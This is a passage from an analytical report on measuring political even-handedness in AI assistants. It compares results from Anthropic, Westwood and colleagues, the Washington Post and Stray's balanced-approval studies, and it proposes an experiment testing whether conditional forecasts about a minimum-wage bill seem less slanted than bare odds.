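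Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Because using one of its own models as the grader could look biased, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the models grade consistently with each other, but both could miss the same bias.

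### Tests by outsiders

Sean Westwood, who also ran the experiments on election odds and turnout, worked with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall to put 30 political questions to 24 models and ask more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the replies. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans and Democrats agreed, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, users found the replies less biased and of higher quality.

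Hall acknowledges that perceptions are an imperfect guide, because a reply that users consider neutral may be factually wrong. Forecasts make this problem worse because users can't check a 40% chance of job losses, so their ratings may depend on whether they like the number.

The Washington Post reused the questions in June 2026 but limited replies to 30 words. A reporter read each reply and recorded whether it included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its replies. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time, even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. A model can therefore score well on this measure by presenting a case for almost any position.

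OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided replies. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more space for context. The objection partly holds for forecasts, because the word limit would allow the bare odds and the single conditional but not the pair with two outcomes, which takes 39 words.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes the most ambitious standard in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He rejects the idea that a neutral assistant should never change anyone's mind. Such an assistant would have to hide good evidence whenever it was persuasive. Under his standard, "maximum equal approval", the best reply is the one that the most people on each side say fairly includes their view, with equal approval from both sides.

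Suppose supporters of the minimum-wage bill score two replies 0.50 and 0.66, and opponents score them 0.50 and 0.64. The second reply is better under Stray's standard even though its scores aren't equal, because both sides prefer it. The standard picks the reply with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores only among replies that can't be improved for one side without making them worse for the other.

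Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested this with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including a $15 federal minimum wage. They took questions from Reddit, such as "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?", and had models answer in about 150 words. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one reply about each. The researchers converted agreement with "I approve of this AI response" to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

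| Reply | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, usual reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual reply | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual reply | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Grok, usual reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced replies came closest to the standard on 12 of the 20 issues. People approved of a balanced reply only slightly less than one that took their side, which suggests that an assistant could present both sides without driving users away. On abortion, though, conservatives' approval fell by 26 points.

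A few participants complained that a reply had applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral question, which they found dehumanising. Someone who thinks that every full-time worker deserves a living wage might react the same way to a forecast with four percentages. Another participant praised Gemini's minimum-wage reply for pointing out that a higher minimum "can hurt people as well", which suggests that people can approve of a reply that challenges them.

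Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values and left disputes of fact for later work. They expect people to reject misleading arguments, so seeking approval from both sides should push models towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Choosing a forecast by approval would be risky. If the best estimates were 50% and 20%, and both sides preferred to hear 40% and 25%, this method would select the wrong numbers. Approval is better suited to choosing which outcomes to mention and how to describe them, once the forecaster has settled the numbers.

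The four tests that compared several companies' models also give noticeably different pictures of the same companies:

| Company | Even-handedness (Anthropic, 2025) | Slant seen by users (Westwood and others, 2025) | Sides presented (Washington Post, 2026) | Liberal minus conservative approval (Stray and colleagues, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% | Strongest left lean | 80% left only | 0.12 |
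| Google | 97% | Close to neutral | Over 90% both | 0.07 |
| xAI | 96% | Second-strongest left lean | More often left only than right only | 0.01 |

The tests used different versions of the models, which could explain some of the disagreement, but they also measured different things. Grok treated opposing requests alike in Anthropic's test, yet most of its one-sided replies in the Post's test leaned left. In Stray's test, it got nearly equal approval from both sides, but too little from either to meet the standard.

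### Which tests would catch a slanted condition?

An assistant could answer every question about the minimum-wage bill with "If the bill passes, there is about a 40% chance of job losses" and never mention pay or what happens if the bill fails.

Anthropic's main measure could miss this entirely because it detects only differences in how the assistant treats the two sides. A supporter and an opponent who both ask what the bill would do get the same reply, even if that reply is slanted. Anthropic's separate measure of opposing views might catch the omission.

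OpenAI's grader could mark the reply down for one-sided coverage, but only if it can detect that a single accurate forecast may leave out a perspective. The Post's reporter would probably have recorded the reply as right-leaning, because job losses are a standard argument against raising the minimum wage.

Ordinary users would probably notice as well. In Westwood's study, people rated a reply from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba as left-leaning. The reply supported abolishing the death penalty and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Stray asks survey respondents whether a reply "includes my view", and many supporters of the bill would say the reply about it doesn't.

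A slanted baseline is much harder to catch. A reply that measures the bill's risk from the current $12 wage has the same form and tone as one that measures it from a compromise of $14, and a reader who sees one has no reason to think of the other. None of the five tests covers this. Including pay as well as jobs gives some protection, because measuring from $14 shrinks both the bill's pay gain and its risk to jobs.

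Testers could look for partisan patterns across replies instead of judging each reply alone. They would ask an assistant about many bills from both parties and record the condition, baseline and first outcome in each reply, then repeat the questions with the sponsors' parties swapped, as in the study of parliamentary motions. An assistant that opened with harms more often when a bill was presented as Republican would fail the test, even if all its forecasts were accurate.

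The five tests also don't check whether forecasts come true. An assistant could raise the 40% figure to 60%, keep the balanced wording and score the same on most of them. A neutrality test for forecasts needs an accuracy test alongside it.

### A proposed experiment

No published experiment seems to compare how slanted people find conditional forecasts with how slanted they find bare odds, though one is needed. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief based on Fisher and colleagues' work, calls for research into which approximations of neutrality users value.

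*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which tested the effect of the assistant's reputation. 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, and people who saw it wrote and argued more. So an accurate forecast may do little good if users think the assistant is biased against them. But the chatbot had the same instructions for every participant, so the experiment can't show whether the form of a forecast affects that suspicion.

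A direct test could randomly assign people to one of seven kinds of reply. For the minimum-wage bill, they would be:

| Reply | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Bare odds, one outcome | 30% chance of job losses |
| Bare odds, two outcomes | 30% chance of job losses, 55% chance of higher pay |
| Single conditional | 40% chance of job losses if the bill passes |
| Pair, one outcome | 40% if the bill passes, 25% if it fails |
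| Pair, two outcomes | The same, plus 80% and 45% for higher pay |
| Full reply | The pair with two outcomes, the bill's chance of passing and the note about causes |
| Pair with a compromise baseline | 40% if the bill passes, 30% if the legislature settles on $14 |

The two-outcome version of the bare odds is essential. Without it, a good result for the two-outcome pair might be wrongly attributed to the word "if" when it came entirely from mentioning pay.

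The experiment should cover proposals from both sides, or it will measure attitudes to one party's ideas. Stray's list includes suitable ones: liberals tend to favour a higher minimum wage, a carbon tax and cancelling student debt, while conservatives tend to favour school vouchers, mass deportation and the death penalty. The wording of the user's question should vary between "What would this do?", "Will it cause this harm?" and "What are the odds of this harm?" Among participants shown a reply with only one outcome, half should see the outcome that supporters cite and half the one that opponents cite.

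**Measures.** Participants would state their position on each proposal, read a reply and rate it using Stray's statements. The main measure would be agreement with "This AI response is biased against my view", reported separately for supporters and opponents. Partisans often see bias even in balanced coverage, so differences between replies matter more than any one reply's rating. Participants would also say whether the reply had answered the question, whether the assistant seemed to recommend anything, and how much they thought the proposal would change the risk. A week later they would report what they remembered, which would show how many had forgotten that the forecast was conditional.

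A change in support for the proposal wouldn't count as bias by itself, for the reason Stray gives. Someone who learns that a bill raises the risk of job losses by 15 points may have good cause to support it less.

The experiment would be affordable. Suppose ratings on the 0-to-1 scale have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.05, a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, they need about 565 ratings from each side for each kind of reply. Seven kinds of reply and two sides make about 7,900 ratings, or roughly 2,000 people if each person rates four replies. That is about a quarter of the number in Stray's study. They would need somewhat more people if each person tends to give similar ratings to different replies.

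The decisive comparison is between the pair and the bare odds when both give two outcomes. If the proposal is right, the pair will seem less biased by at least 0.05 on average, without seeming more biased to either side. If the two scored the same, a sample of this size would rule out an average improvement of more than about 0.025. The claim that conditional forecasts reduce perceived slant would then have failed, though they might still help people understand a bill. Companies would do better to have their assistants mention an outcome that each side cares about.
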